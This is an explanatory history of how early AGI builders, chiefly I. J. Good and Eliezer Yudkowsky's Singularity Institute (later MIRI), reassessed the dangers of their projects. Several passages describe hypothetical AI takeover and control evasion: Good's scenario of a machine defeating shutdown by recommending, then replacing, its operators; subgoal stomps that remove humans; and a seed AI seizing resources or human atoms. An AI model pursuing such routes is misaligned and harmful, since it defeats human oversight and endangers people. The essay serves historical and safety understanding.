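# How Early AGI Builders Reassessed the Danger of Their Own Projects

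## What is AGI, and what does it mean to reassess the danger of building it?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do practically any cognitive task a human can do. A single system that could learn an accountant's job one week and a chemist's the next would qualify, but a program that can only play chess would not, even if it beat the world champion. Researchers have wanted to build such a system since the 1950s. The ambition spread to start-ups and internet mailing lists from the late 1990s, and later to some of the richest laboratories in the world. Some of the people involved came to believe that their own work was dangerous, or would be if it succeeded, while others with much the same information did not change their minds.

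Most of the fear is about what might follow AGI. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. The same system would beat the best mathematician at proofs and the best general at strategy. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good, described how one might arise. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpasses people at intellectual work can design a better machine than people can, and that machine can design a better one still. Good called this hypothesised runaway growth the intelligence explosion.

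Suppose an AI needs a year to design a successor that works twice as fast. The successor needs six months for the next round, its own successor needs three, and the endless series fits into two years, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. This assumes that every round takes the same amount of work. If each improvement is twice as hard to find as the one before, every round takes a year and there is no intelligence explosion. Good's reasoning is therefore not a proof, although the documentary filmmaker James Barrat calls it one in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

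A seed AI is a program that starts out less capable than a human and is designed to make itself more capable by rewriting its own code. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000, and it set out to build a seed AI. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute's official purpose until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for AI designed to be reliably good for humans.

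Much of what he meant is now called alignment, the broader problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947) illustrates this well. Its robots have orders to serve people and guard them from harm, which they carry out so thoroughly that they interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. The harm happens because the orders don't match what the robots' makers wanted, not because the robots rebel or malfunction.

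The last term is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About three-quarters of the things a well-calibrated person calls 75% likely come true. A small example comes from *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI danger that Luke Muehlhauser posted as lukeprog (2012). In May 2013 a reader asked him there when Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* would go on sale. He gave a 75% interval of October 2013 to April 2014, and in September he replaced it with March 2014 to June 2015. The book came out in July 2014, outside the first interval but inside the second. One miss doesn't show poor calibration, since someone whose 75% intervals never missed would be badly calibrated too. But it takes many forecasts to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one, so calibration is hard to check for a catastrophe that ends humanity, which can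 happen only once.

### Four beliefs behind one sentence

When a builder says "I changed my mind about the danger", the sentence can refer to any of four beliefs.

A reassessment may be about whether the project will work. Someone who decides that their program will never be capable of much no longer has a reason to fear it, even though their view of how dangerous a working AGI would be hasn't changed.

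A reassessment may be about timing. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if the Singularity, meaning the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, came before 2005 or after 2030. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) reported that friends kept asking whether things were on schedule, and he stood by the same dates. Someone who accepts that forecast could expect either paradise or ruin.

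A reassessment may be about whether a working system would do harm. People who talk about AI risk usually have this question in mind, and it is the one builders have had the least direct evidence about.

Or the reassessment may be about what the builder should do, which doesn't follow simply from the other beliefs. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", but in the same passage, which lukeprog quotes, he argued for hurrying towards them. He thought a lethal virus or an asteroid would turn up sooner or later, and only a fast-growing culture would have a chance of surviving it. So a builder who fears AGI may stop, or may carry on, either for Moravec's reason or to build it before somebody more careless does.

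A reassessment is a documented change in a builder's view of how likely their project, or the technology it advances, is to cause serious harm. This excludes builders who quit because the money ran out, and those who feared AGI from the start and later thought of a new way to handle it. The trigger is the event, argument or observation that caused the change, according to the person or the surviving record.

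### Two ways to be wrong

The beliefs about success and about harm combine by multiplication:

*chance of catastrophe from a project = chance that it produces a powerful system × chance of catastrophe if it does*

The risk is P(C) = P(S) × P(C | S), where S stands for the project producing a powerful system and C for the catastrophe. A project with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success and a 50% chance of disaster if it succeeds carries a risk of one in two thousand. The chance of success means little without a deadline, such as 2010 or 2050.

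The formula assumes that a project causes no catastrophe if it produces nothing powerful. This is nearly true of the project alone, but less true of the technology as a whole, because a failed project can train people and publish methods that help a later one succeed.

A builder can misjudge either of the two factors that are multiplied to estimate a project's danger. A capability error is a wrong estimate of whether the project will produce a powerful system. A harm error is a wrong estimate of how likely such a system, once built, is to do serious damage. A project's failure can reveal a capability error but not a harm error. If a builder promises a superintelligence by 2010 and 2010 passes without one, the promise has clearly failed. If the same builder also promised that the superintelligence would be kind, its absence is no evidence either way. An AGI project that collapses harmlessly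 may have been harmless because its makers understood the danger, or only because their program didn't work.

The errors can also offset each other. If a builder greatly overrates the chance of success and greatly underrates the harm that success would bring, the product of the two estimates may be close to the truth even though both are wrong. When the program fails, the builder's overconfidence becomes obvious, but the builder remains complacent about the harm going into the next project, which might have more computers.

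### I. J. Good changes a word

Good is a slightly odd person to begin with, because he never ran an AGI project, but he had firsthand experience with computers. At Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, he was a statistician under Alan Turing and helped design a version of Colossus, an early electronic computer. In 1958–59 he spent a few weeks consulting for IBM, where he evaluated the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network (a system of simple connected units loosely modelled on brain cells). He said in *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996) that the Perceptron and a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb "provoked" the 1965 paper.

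The paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good used "ultraintelligent machine" to mean roughly what people now call a superintelligence. He expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, a reasonable guess for 1965. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, a forecast quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*.

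Good's most famous line calls the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat complains that almost everybody leaves out this condition, and the version at organism.earth stops just before it. The condition suggests that Good expected people to learn how to control the machine by asking it.

Thirty-three years later, Good took back the opening sentence about survival. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society, a professional body for computing, gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. In the text that Barrat prints, Good attributes the sentence to the Cold War and adds that he now suspects the right word is "extinction". He thought international competition meant that nobody could prevent the machines from taking over, and he called us "lemmings".

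All this rests on one document, the biography. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant since 1980, gave Barrat a copy after Good died in 2009. Nobody had read it aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat thinks that probably only Pendleton knew it existed. The IEEE Computer Society's profile, *Irving John (Jack) Good*, confirms the award but contains nothing about extinction. When Virginia Tech, Good's university, reissued the 1965 paper in 2005, the abstract still had "survival", as expected in a reprint. Barrat was also hardly neutral, since he already believed that an intelligence explosion would end badly and was glad to find that Good agreed.

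Even so, there is little reason to doubt the note. Before she went looking for the paper, Pendleton told Barrat from memory that Good had changed his mind. The note also quotes the 1965 text accurately, including a phrase from its abstract about man building the "deus ex machina in his own image". It is harder to say how much the note shows, because "suspects" is a weak verb. Good had spent his career putting numbers on beliefs, and in 1951, as he told Banks, he had proposed a way of paying forecasters that rewards honest probabilities, but he gave no probability for this suspicion.

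Good's reversal is also smaller than the 1965 paper and the 1998 note alone suggest. In a 1959 paper, quoted by lukeprog, he had already written that an explosion of machine design might lead "to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) proposed founding an association to deal with the dangers. In the same year, he warned that pulling the plug would not be a reliable defence, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. By the time he wrote the award biography, he had considered extinction a possible outcome for almost forty years, and what changed was how much weight he gave it.

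The note shows a partial change of mind across the four beliefs. Good still expected an ultraintelligent machine to be built. He gave no new date, though his old forecast had two years left and looked unlikely to come true. His estimate of harm rose because he thought rival countries would not hold back from building the machine. He did not write that it would be less docile than he had supposed.

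Good went from urging haste to making no recommendation about what to do. The formula doesn't fully capture that shift because it has no term for the danger of not building the machine, which Good raised in the first sentence of his 1965 paper. Anyone deciding whether to build AGI has to compare that danger with the danger of building it. A person can therefore turn against building AGI without thinking it any more dangerous than before, if they come to think that humanity could manage without it.

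### The evidence and the people

Much of what we know about such changes comes from accounts given long afterwards. When Good spoke to Banks in 1993, he traced his paper of nearly three decades earlier to neural networks. Barrat, who also interviewed Good's friends, puts more weight on the war and the Cold War. Both explanations may be right. But Barrat dates the IBM work to 1960 and the idea of the intelligence explosion to two years later, whereas the IEEE Computer Society profile dates the IBM work to 1958–59, and the idea already appears in the 1959 paper. If a writer with access to the papers and the friends can get the order of events wrong, so can builders remembering their own conversions, and they have more reason to want a tidy story. Where letters, mailing-list posts and plans from the time survive, they deserve more trust than memoirs.

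Publicity also distorts the record. Builders who change their minds have something to announce, and journalists like to report it, but builders whose views stay the same have no reason to write an essay about it. If five builders in a hundred changed their minds and all five published their reasons, someone who read only those essays would think such reversals were normal. Well-known cases can therefore show why particular people changed their minds, but not how common such changes are.

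Some of the best-known figures are not converts, because they already feared AGI when they founded their companies. This is true of the leaders of OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic. The *Timeline of AI safety* records that Dario and Daniela Amodei started Anthropic with other former OpenAI staff in 2021.

| Person | Project and years | First view | Later view |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good | Theory of an ultraintelligent machine, from 1959 | Human survival depends on building it early | By 1998, suspected it would bring extinction |
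| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Seed AI; Singularity Institute, from 2000 | A superintelligence would work out for itself what is right | It would pursue whatever goals its design gave it, with fatal results if the builders got them wrong |
| Ben Goertzel | Webmind, Novamente and OpenCog, from the late 1990s | AGI will probably turn out well if people guide it well | Much the same; rejects the argument that AGI is deadly by default |
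| Sam Altman | OpenAI, from 2015 | Feared superintelligence from the start | Still calls the risk serious; favours building and releasing in steps |
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI, then Anthropic from 2021 | Worried from the start | Still worried; builds leading models all the same |
| Connor Leahy | A copy of OpenAI's language model GPT-2, 2019; the volunteer group EleutherAI, from 2020 | Open release does more good than harm | Withheld his copy; later campaigned against the race to AGI |
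| Geoffrey Hinton | Neural networks, from the 1970s | Machines smarter than people are decades away | From 2023: they may be near, and may take control |
| Yoshua Bengio | Neural networks, from the 1980s | Catastrophic risk is too distant to be pressing | From 2023: it is urgent |
| Yann LeCun | Neural networks, from the 1980s | Intelligent machines would have no drive to take over | Unchanged |

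## What did Eliezer Yudkowsky plan to build, and why did he stop in 2002?

In September 1998, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 18, told an internet mailing list that he had written about half of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a manual for building a superintelligence. *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (1998), his announcement, also listed alternative titles, including "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps". A "Power" was a godlike being in Vernor Vinge's fiction. By the summer of 2000, Yudkowsky had an institute and a funder. In late 2002, he decided that his design, to the extent it made sense at all, would have wiped out humanity, and that he was not ready to write code.

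Yudkowsky told this story from memory in a series of essays in 2008, where he treats his past selves, such as "Eliezer1997" and "Eliezer2001", almost as separate people. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he admits that he can't stand reading his old writing, that people who were there have already corrected him once, and that he isn't sure what order things happened in, "let alone what year". His old writing survives and is a better place to start.

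### A program that reads its own code

The manual grew out of an argument with the philosopher Max More, who was sure people would one day build human-level AI but doubted it would progress directly to superintelligence. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, answered with an argument about three quantities. Power is the computing available to the program. Efficiency is how much intelligence the program gets from a given amount of power. Intelligence lets the program rewrite its code to be more efficient, so greater intelligence increases efficiency, which increases intelligence further.

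This is Good's intelligence explosion again, and it depends on the gains not shrinking. If each gain is half the size of the one before, the program soon stalls. Yudkowsky's term for a stall was "bottleneck", and his term for the point where the gains stop shrinking was "Transcend Point". He guessed that the program would get stuck when it could tune its code but couldn't yet understand its overall design, and that once past this bottleneck it would quickly surpass the human level. He granted several times that More could be right.

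Yudkowsky wanted to build an AI from many modules, each covering one subject, such as chess or stock prices. He didn't expect intelligence to come from one simple principle and a lot of hardware. Each module had to represent the things in its subject, notice simple facts about them, understand how those facts related to a goal, and invent something to achieve it. The most important subject was computer code. People have a visual cortex for images but nothing similar for code, so *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) compares a human programmer to a blind painter working pixel by pixel. An AI with a "codic cortex" would see code directly, including its own.

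His main precedent was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had come up with ideas no human had, in fields from game-playing to chip design. Yudkowsky thought it was the only attempt anyone had made to build a whole artificial mind. He found this "oddly comforting", since it meant there was no long history of failure to worry about.

### The plan

In June 1999 a reader of the manual asked whether he had started building. He replied, in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept* (1999), that he was designing a programming language first, because neither the hardware industry nor the software industry was ready for the AI. On 1 January 2000 he posted the full plan, which ran to 403 kilobytes. It went roughly like this:

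1. Write Flare, a programming language whose programs other programs can easily read and annotate.
2. Build Aicore, an open-source AI toolkit that helps people write and debug software.
3. Let companies adopt Aicore because it makes software cheaper, so that an industry grows up around it as one had around Linux.
4. Improve the toolkit until it can read and rewrite any code, including its own.
5. Turn the best version into Elisson, the seed AI proper.
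6. Quietly rent a supercomputer and run Elisson until it is superintelligent.

After that, Elisson would be in charge. If the money allowed, the institute would keep a small nanotechnology lab in the basement for Elisson to use. Yudkowsky thought that within days or weeks Elisson could make molecular machines that would copy themselves, spread unnoticed around the world and disable nuclear weapons. Then human deaths, which numbered 150,000 a day, would stop.

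Yudkowsky wanted volunteers because he thought a mind was too complex for any one project to pay for. He asked for a modest sum, about $100,000 to get started and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. It would support one programmer working on Flare and Yudkowsky himself working on Aicore. If governments made AI research too difficult, he thought the project should be ready to move to Australia or, if necessary, China, and that it might have to go underground.

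### Racing nanotechnology

Yudkowsky was in a hurry to build AI because, without a special effort, nanotechnology seemed likely to arrive first. He meant nanotechnology in Eric Drexler's sense of machines that build things molecule by molecule, and he expected armies to get hold of it and fight a war that could kill everyone. If nobody made a special effort on either technology, he gave nanotechnology even odds of arriving by 2010 or earlier, and AI even odds of arriving by 2020.

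So he set 2010 as the target for finishing the AI and said that 2005 would be better, though he admitted that his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt was looking a little unrealistic. He said 2010 was "not the most likely date" but the probable deadline for finishing before more destructive technologies arrived. He left this caveat out of his announcement of the plan, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), where he wrote only that the target date was 2010 if work began soon.

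The plan included a method for making such choices. For each possible action, the planner lists the futures that could follow, multiplies the probability of each by its value, and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose that hurrying cuts the chance of a nanotechnology war from 30% to 20%, and that such a war would be as bad as the AI killing everyone. Hurrying is then worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of the AI killing everyone by less than ten percentage points. Anyone using the method therefore needs some idea of how dangerous the AI is.

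Yudkowsky planned precautions for the later stages, but he wrote that humanity could not afford to be "picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get". That position is reasonable only if every likely kind of Singularity is better than a nanotechnology war. He had an argument that the AI would do the right thing.

### Why a superintelligence would do what is right

Yudkowsky (1999) explained the core of his argument to Nick Bostrom in *Re: FAQ Additions (Posthuman mind control)*. Either some goal has value or none does. If none does, all choices are equally good, so that possibility gives no reason to prefer any of them. It is therefore safe to act as if some goal has value.

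In symbols, let p be the probability that some goal has value, and V(a) the value of an action a if so. The expected value of the action is

*p × V(a) + (1 − p) × 0*

and the difference between two actions is p × [V(a) − V(b)]. Changing p changes the size of the difference but never which action comes out ahead, unless p is zero. The arithmetic is fine.

The rest of the argument is that nobody knows what the valuable goal is, despite millennia of philosophical debate, but a more intelligent mind would have a better chance of finding it, so people should build one. An AI that started with no goals could follow the same reasoning and would then look for the goal by itself.

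Yudkowsky therefore concluded that programmers should not give the AI goals of their own, a rule he called the Prime Directive. In *Re: AI Prime Directive*, Yudkowsky (1998) summarized it for the list as no coercions, no lies, and "let the AI make up its own bloody mind". Another subscriber, Michael Lorrey, suggested telling the AI to pursue its own long-term rational self-interest. Yudkowsky answered that this was also a coercion, because the AI could not have thought of it using pure logic. When Lorrey persisted, Yudkowsky told him that programmers weren't supposed to "tell" the AI anything.

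Yudkowsky knew at the time that his project might end in human extinction, and he thought that if it did, extinction would have been the right thing. In *Singularity Analysis* he accepted that the ultimate good might mean "rendering down all of humanity for spare atoms". He saw excellent arguments both for and against the idea that superintelligences would value humans, and the arguments changed every month. He was much more confident that superintelligences would throw out any arbitrary goals their programmers had given them, and he put the probability that there was a point at which rational goals were certain to win at 85%.

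Dan Fabulich, another subscriber, found the flaw in the argument within a month of the post to Bostrom. In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999), he pointed out a third possibility besides "some goal has value for everyone" and "no goal has value at all", which is that a goal can have value for one person and not for another. If this third case has probability q, and S(a) is what an action is worth to you personally, the sum gains a term q × S(a) that doesn't cancel. If the AI breaks you down for spare parts, S(a) is very low, so you have a good reason not to help build the AI, whatever it thinks.

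Yudkowsky came to much the same diagnosis. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008) says he had taken "right" to mean whatever would compel any mind at all to act. On that definition, if no argument compels every possible mind, nothing is right and that whole scenario has zero value. But people who would rather not die aren't claiming that every possible mind must agree with them, and they can have something to lose even if there is no universally compelling morality for a machine to discover. A machine can also understand what people mean by "right" without being motivated to act on it.

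### 2000: what about Brian Atkins?

For a while Yudkowsky grew more confident. In May 2000 he released a new version of the manual and told the list, in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000), that "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." On 27 July he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins). By 1 September, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he had marked large parts of the January plan as obsolete. A private team would now build the seed AI in three stages, and the institute had no current plans for open source. He explained that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources.

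At about this time he had the seemingly minor thought that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless, as he recounts in *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008).

Yudkowsky could reply that if life is meaningless then nothing is right, including respecting that preference. But the people who held it would still have a reason to back a rival project that promised to respect it. This bothered him, because he had believed that his argument left nobody on Earth with a fair reason to oppose him. Atkins, who was paying for the institute, would probably prefer not to die, and Yudkowsky felt that somebody who helps you out of altruism shouldn't have cause to regret it.

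So he began to work out a fallback, which meant deciding what a superintelligence should do if it found no purpose of its own and how a programmer would write that down. He saw this as patching a small hole in an otherwise perfect theory. It was the first time he had tried to specify a morality in technical detail, and in the essay he argues that doing so mattered far more than his reasons for starting.

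The archive supports his account on the main point. On 14 September 2000, seven weeks after the founding, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote in *Re: Goals was: Transparency and IP* that he now believed programmers could give an AI default goals in case there was no "meaning of life", which he had not believed two years earlier. He didn't mention his funder there, so that part of the story depends on his memory. He also didn't sound shaken. He wrote that if he had to write a complete set of instructions for the AI "RIGHT NOW", he could, though he would have to take some dangerous shortcuts.

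The idea was less new than it appears in the essay. Bostrom had suggested nearly the same fallback in February 1999, when he asked Yudkowsky why they shouldn't start the AI off with respect for human rights, since it could change its values if it discovered an objective morality. Yudkowsky replied that he could be happy with this as the outcome of a debate, but he worried that built-in goals might drive the AI insane. Fabulich's objection followed in March. There is no way to tell whether either of them gave Yudkowsky the idea that came to him in 2000, but he had heard it from other people more than a year earlier.

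### 2001: a contingency plan

The fallback became a book, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which Yudkowsky published in June, a month after a short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001). According to the Alignment Forum's *Creating Friendly AI* page, the book is about how to structure a goal system rather than which goals to put in it.

One of the failures it covers is the "subgoal stomp". His September 2000 post gives a good example. Suppose an AI has the goal of being friendly to humans, and humans are interfering with that goal. The AI should remove the interference. If it removes the humans instead, the subgoal has overridden the goal it was meant to serve.

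Yudkowsky's book explained how to give an AI goals, a big change from the Prime Directive three years earlier, when he had wanted programmers to tell the AI nothing. But his strategy hardly changed. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), he describes Friendly AI at this stage as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". The institute still planned to start coding as soon as it had enough money.

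Flare, the first step of the old plan, is a good example. On 16 July 2001, in *PROJ: Flare*, Yudkowsky (2001) was looking for someone to lead the work. Flare would store programs, their data and ideally the state of a running program in XML, a labelled text format that is easy to extend with notes. The project had no funding, but a programmer in Atlanta had offered to run it part-time as a volunteer. According to Timelines, the institute announced a formal launch under Dmitriy Myshkin a week later and cancelled the project in 2003.

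### 2002: the optimization process

In April 2002 Yudkowsky circulated a draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), a book chapter that divided intelligence into five levels, from code at the bottom to deliberation at the top. A reader, Emil Gilliam, pointed out that Yudkowsky's proposed AI looked a lot like his picture of the human mind. Yudkowsky answered that a completely alien design would probably be too hard to build, because the builders wouldn't understand it.

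Yudkowsky made the "embarrassing confession" that his mind was changed by a science fiction story he was trying to write, which he still hadn't finished in 2008. The plot involved a physical effect that guarantees some outcome. If C has to happen, then B, which leads to C, has to happen first, and so does A, which leads to B. Events would look planned to an observer, even though the effect has no mind or goals.

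Yudkowsky had already been comparing human intelligence and natural selection, which both produce very improbable results, and had treated them as opposites. A third example led him to ask what all three had in common. He concluded that each one "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible", and he called anything that does this an optimization process.

The change of vocabulary mattered because the old vocabulary had shaped people's expectations. If intelligence means achieving goals, it is natural to ask whether the goals are wise and to expect a very intelligent being to ask the same thing, though nobody would expect that of the effect in the story.

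An AI of the kind he now pictured has a model and a utility function. The model estimates P(o | a), the probability that action a leads to outcome o. The utility function U(o) gives each outcome a score. The AI takes the action with the highest value of

*Σ P(o | a) × U(o)*

added up over all the outcomes. Learning more about the world improves P. It doesn't improve U, unless the U that the AI already has favours a change. An AI that scores outcomes by the number of paperclips can become expert in physics, psychology and moral philosophy, and it will use all three to make paperclips. For an AI built this way, the hope that greater intelligence would bring better goals has nothing left to rest on.

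He then concluded that his old design would have turned everything it could ever reach into generic tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". He doesn't explain why, but the reason can be inferred from his post to Bostrom. The AI was supposed to act as if some unknown goal had value, and to do whatever helps with goals in general. Computers and energy help with almost any goal, so an AI that never found the goal would keep collecting them, and it could also use the atoms in human bodies. In 1998 Yudkowsky had expected an AI in this position to become inactive, but only once it was certain that nothing had value, and a careful reasoner might never be certain of that.

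In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky dates this to late 2002. He responded by stopping and saying "I'm not ready to write code", which he remembers as very hard to say. Other people in the field respected code, or at least someone who claimed to be ready to write it given funding. They had no category for a person who intended to build an AGI, didn't know how, and was trying to find out.

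He had also often argued that if he slowed down to work on safety, more careless projects would win. He now thought he had been worrying about the wrong thing, because being the most careful project in the race doesn't help if your own AI kills you. He realised he had never really believed that his own AI could kill him.

Yudkowsky's belief about harm changed the most. He also lowered his opinion of his own readiness to build a superintelligence. That was a correction about capability, but he made it because he had seen how much a safe design would require. He did not decide that superintelligence was impossible or far away.

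### Did small concessions slow him down?

About two years passed between Yudkowsky's first doubt and his decision to stop. He blames the delay on having Friendly AI as a fallback, which let him admit a 10% chance, and later a 20% chance, that his theory of morality was wrong without feeling that the world was lost. Each time, he adjusted his justification for the plan but kept the plan. No single shock was large enough to make him start over. He thinks people instinctively protect their strategies and any position they have defended in public, and he advises admitting one huge mistake instead of many little ones.

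The habit appears in his posts even before 2000. On 26 February, in *Comparative AI disasters* (1999), he reported having realised that day that his AI didn't need a goal system of the kind he had designed. He had been "flat wrong" to think that it would keep one as it grew more intelligent. Yet in the same message he found a reason to trust the design. He imagined the AI making the same discovery and rewriting itself, and concluded that his design would have kept all its major precautions, whereas a rival design with a fixed goal, which he attributed to Bostrom for the sake of the example, might have broken loose.

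Still, his explanation is only partly convincing. A well-calibrated person should move from 10% to 20% when the evidence arrives in pieces, but Yudkowsky didn't adjust his plan as his estimate rose. In the example above, where hurrying lowers the risk of a nanotechnology war by ten percentage points, a 10% chance that the resulting AI kills everyone would cancel the whole benefit. Someone who redid that calculation would have stopped at the first concession, without needing a shock. Yudkowsky had published the method in January 2000 and remarked there that he had never used the arithmetic.

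In one 2008 essay, Yudkowsky blames the fallback for letting him keep his plan, while in another he credits it with getting him to think about AI morality in technical detail. Both could be true, since he might not have started that work if he had first needed to give up his whole theory in 2000.

### How reliable is the 2008 account?

The September 2000 post, the 2001 book and the 2002 chapter all fit the sequence of stages Yudkowsky describes.

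The date of the final break is less certain, since Yudkowsky gives late 2002 in one essay and says in another that he isn't sure of the year. The institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, dates its shift to the alignment problem to around 2003. MIRI gives a looser range on its history page, 2000–2003, for both Yudkowsky's realisation and the pivot. These dates are compatible, because a small organisation could easily take some months to follow its only well-known researcher. The insight can't have come much later, because by May 2004 he was writing that it would be more accurate to call what he hoped to build a "Really Powerful Optimization Process" than an AI.

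The only evidence for the unfinished story is Yudkowsky's own account, but if he had invented a trigger, he would probably have chosen a more flattering one.

In the essays, Yudkowsky simplifies his past on two points. He wrote in 2008 that his early strategy treated all movement towards superintelligence as "a pure good without a hint of danger". That describes how he behaved, but in 1998 he had openly discussed human extinction and argued that it needn't count against the project. He also presents giving up the open-source plan as the one strategic change he made after accepting that AI could be dangerous. But in a note he added to the plan at the time, he said he gave it up because he had become more optimistic about what a small team could do.

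Yudkowsky still wanted to recruit programmers in 2003, although the essays could also suggest that he gave up on them in 2002. According to Timelines, he told another mailing list on 30 April 2003 that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book about rationality.

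## Why did his institute go on planning to build AGI for years afterwards?

Yudkowsky stopped in 2002 because he realised that his own AI could have killed everyone. He concluded that somebody had to build a safe superintelligence before somebody else built a fatal one. The Singularity Institute adopted this aim in place of its earlier one of building AI quickly, and kept to it for about a decade. On its tax forms for 2007 to 2009, which Timelines quotes, the institute still listed its purpose as developing "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence".

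### A race against careless people

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, explained why waiting looked dangerous. Someone who only wants a self-improving AI can try things until one works, without understanding why, and faster computers make this easier every year. He thought faster computers didn't help at all with making an AI friendly, so each year lowered the skill needed to wipe out humanity but not the skill needed to save it. Any one "meddling dabbler" would probably fail, but he expected there to be many. If he was right, a careful team that gave up would make nobody safer. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic later reasoned in much the same way.

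The paper also proposed that the AI pursue humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would work out what these wishes were and act on the ones people shared. If the wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would shut down safely.

Yudkowsky considered choosing the goal the second-hardest part of the work. The hardest was designing an AI that wouldn't end up with a fatal substitute for the goal its programmers intended. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might cover the solar system in tiny smiley faces.

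His estimate of the difficulty had risen a great deal since 2000, when he thought he could write an AI's instructions on the spot if he took some shortcuts. His trust in his own team had fallen much less. He wrote that he had seen no other proposal that allowed for the programmers being wrong about morality. His own did, because the AI would follow what people would want on reflection, not the programmers' opinions. But that safeguard protects only against mistakes about values, and only if the team gets the engineering right.

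The institute did help start one real AGI project in these years. According to Timelines, it gave a grant in 2008 to found OpenCog, an open-source project led by Ben Goertzel, then the institute's director of research. This was an odd project to fund for an organisation that feared dabblers. The institute later gave OpenCog less priority, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010.

### "'Someone' is us"

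From about 2006 to 2012, the institute spent most of its effort on building a community. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and an online forum, LessWrong, where it hoped to find researchers. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) put open problems in Friendly AI theory first, ahead of recruiting, fundraising and better management, and did not say that the institute would build an AI.

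Yudkowsky did say so in a video that went online the same year. He explained that his job was first to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then to "go and actually build one", because "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." A reader transcribed these remarks in the comments on Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). The video is better evidence of the founder's aims than the strategic plan, which is good evidence of how the institute spent its time.

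In early 2013 the institute became MIRI and rewrote its bylaws as a compromise between the two views. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, was less confident than Yudkowsky that MIRI should try to build the AI. MIRI's *Friendly AI research as effective altruism* (2013) gives his account of the compromise. The new mission was to make sure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact. MIRI would do research, raise awareness, give advice and, "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". Muehlhauser hoped that building it would never be necessary, and noted that few people gave a non-profit research organisation much chance of building the first AI. What had changed was trust in MIRI's own team, more for Muehlhauser than for Yudkowsky.

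That October three sceptics questioned them both: Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky says that civilisation wasn't handling the problem, "so our mission: just go do it". He said this had to happen in a project that had taken the danger seriously from the start, though not necessarily in MIRI's basement. He also said he had never had much hope of approaching some random AGI project in 30 years' time with results that would make its AI safe.

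Much of the case for building depended on a technical claim. Yudkowsky thought you could reuse part of an ordinary AI, such as its vision system, in a Friendly AI, but probably couldn't add Friendliness to a finished AI, because the parts that choose actions or rewrite the system have to be right from the beginning. Steinhardt thought this was more a matter of degree, and that the more safety research people did in advance, the later in a project they could apply it. MIRI could publish its results and let other people build if Steinhardt was right, but if Yudkowsky was right, those results would help only builders who already shared his concern, and he didn't see any such builders.

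### Less time and a harder problem

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that the organisation's senior staff now expected AGI sooner than they had before. They cited the money and talent entering the field, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which had beaten the best professionals without any large new idea. MIRI's researchers still saw a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not exist by 2035, but on average they thought AGI by that date moderately more likely than they had a year or two before. MIRI also began keeping more of its research private, partly to avoid helping anyone reach AGI faster.

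In December, MIRI (2017) described how things might go well, working backwards from a good future. Humanity would need a long stable period in which to decide what it wants. Before that, it would need some powerful new technology to end the period in which any careless AGI project could destroy it. The most likely source of that technology was an AGI working on a few limited science and engineering tasks. MIRI called this a "minimal aligned AGI", meaning a thoroughly aligned system with no more ability than those tasks require. A trustworthy, secretive project with a comfortable lead would have to build it, and MIRI didn't believe any such project existed.

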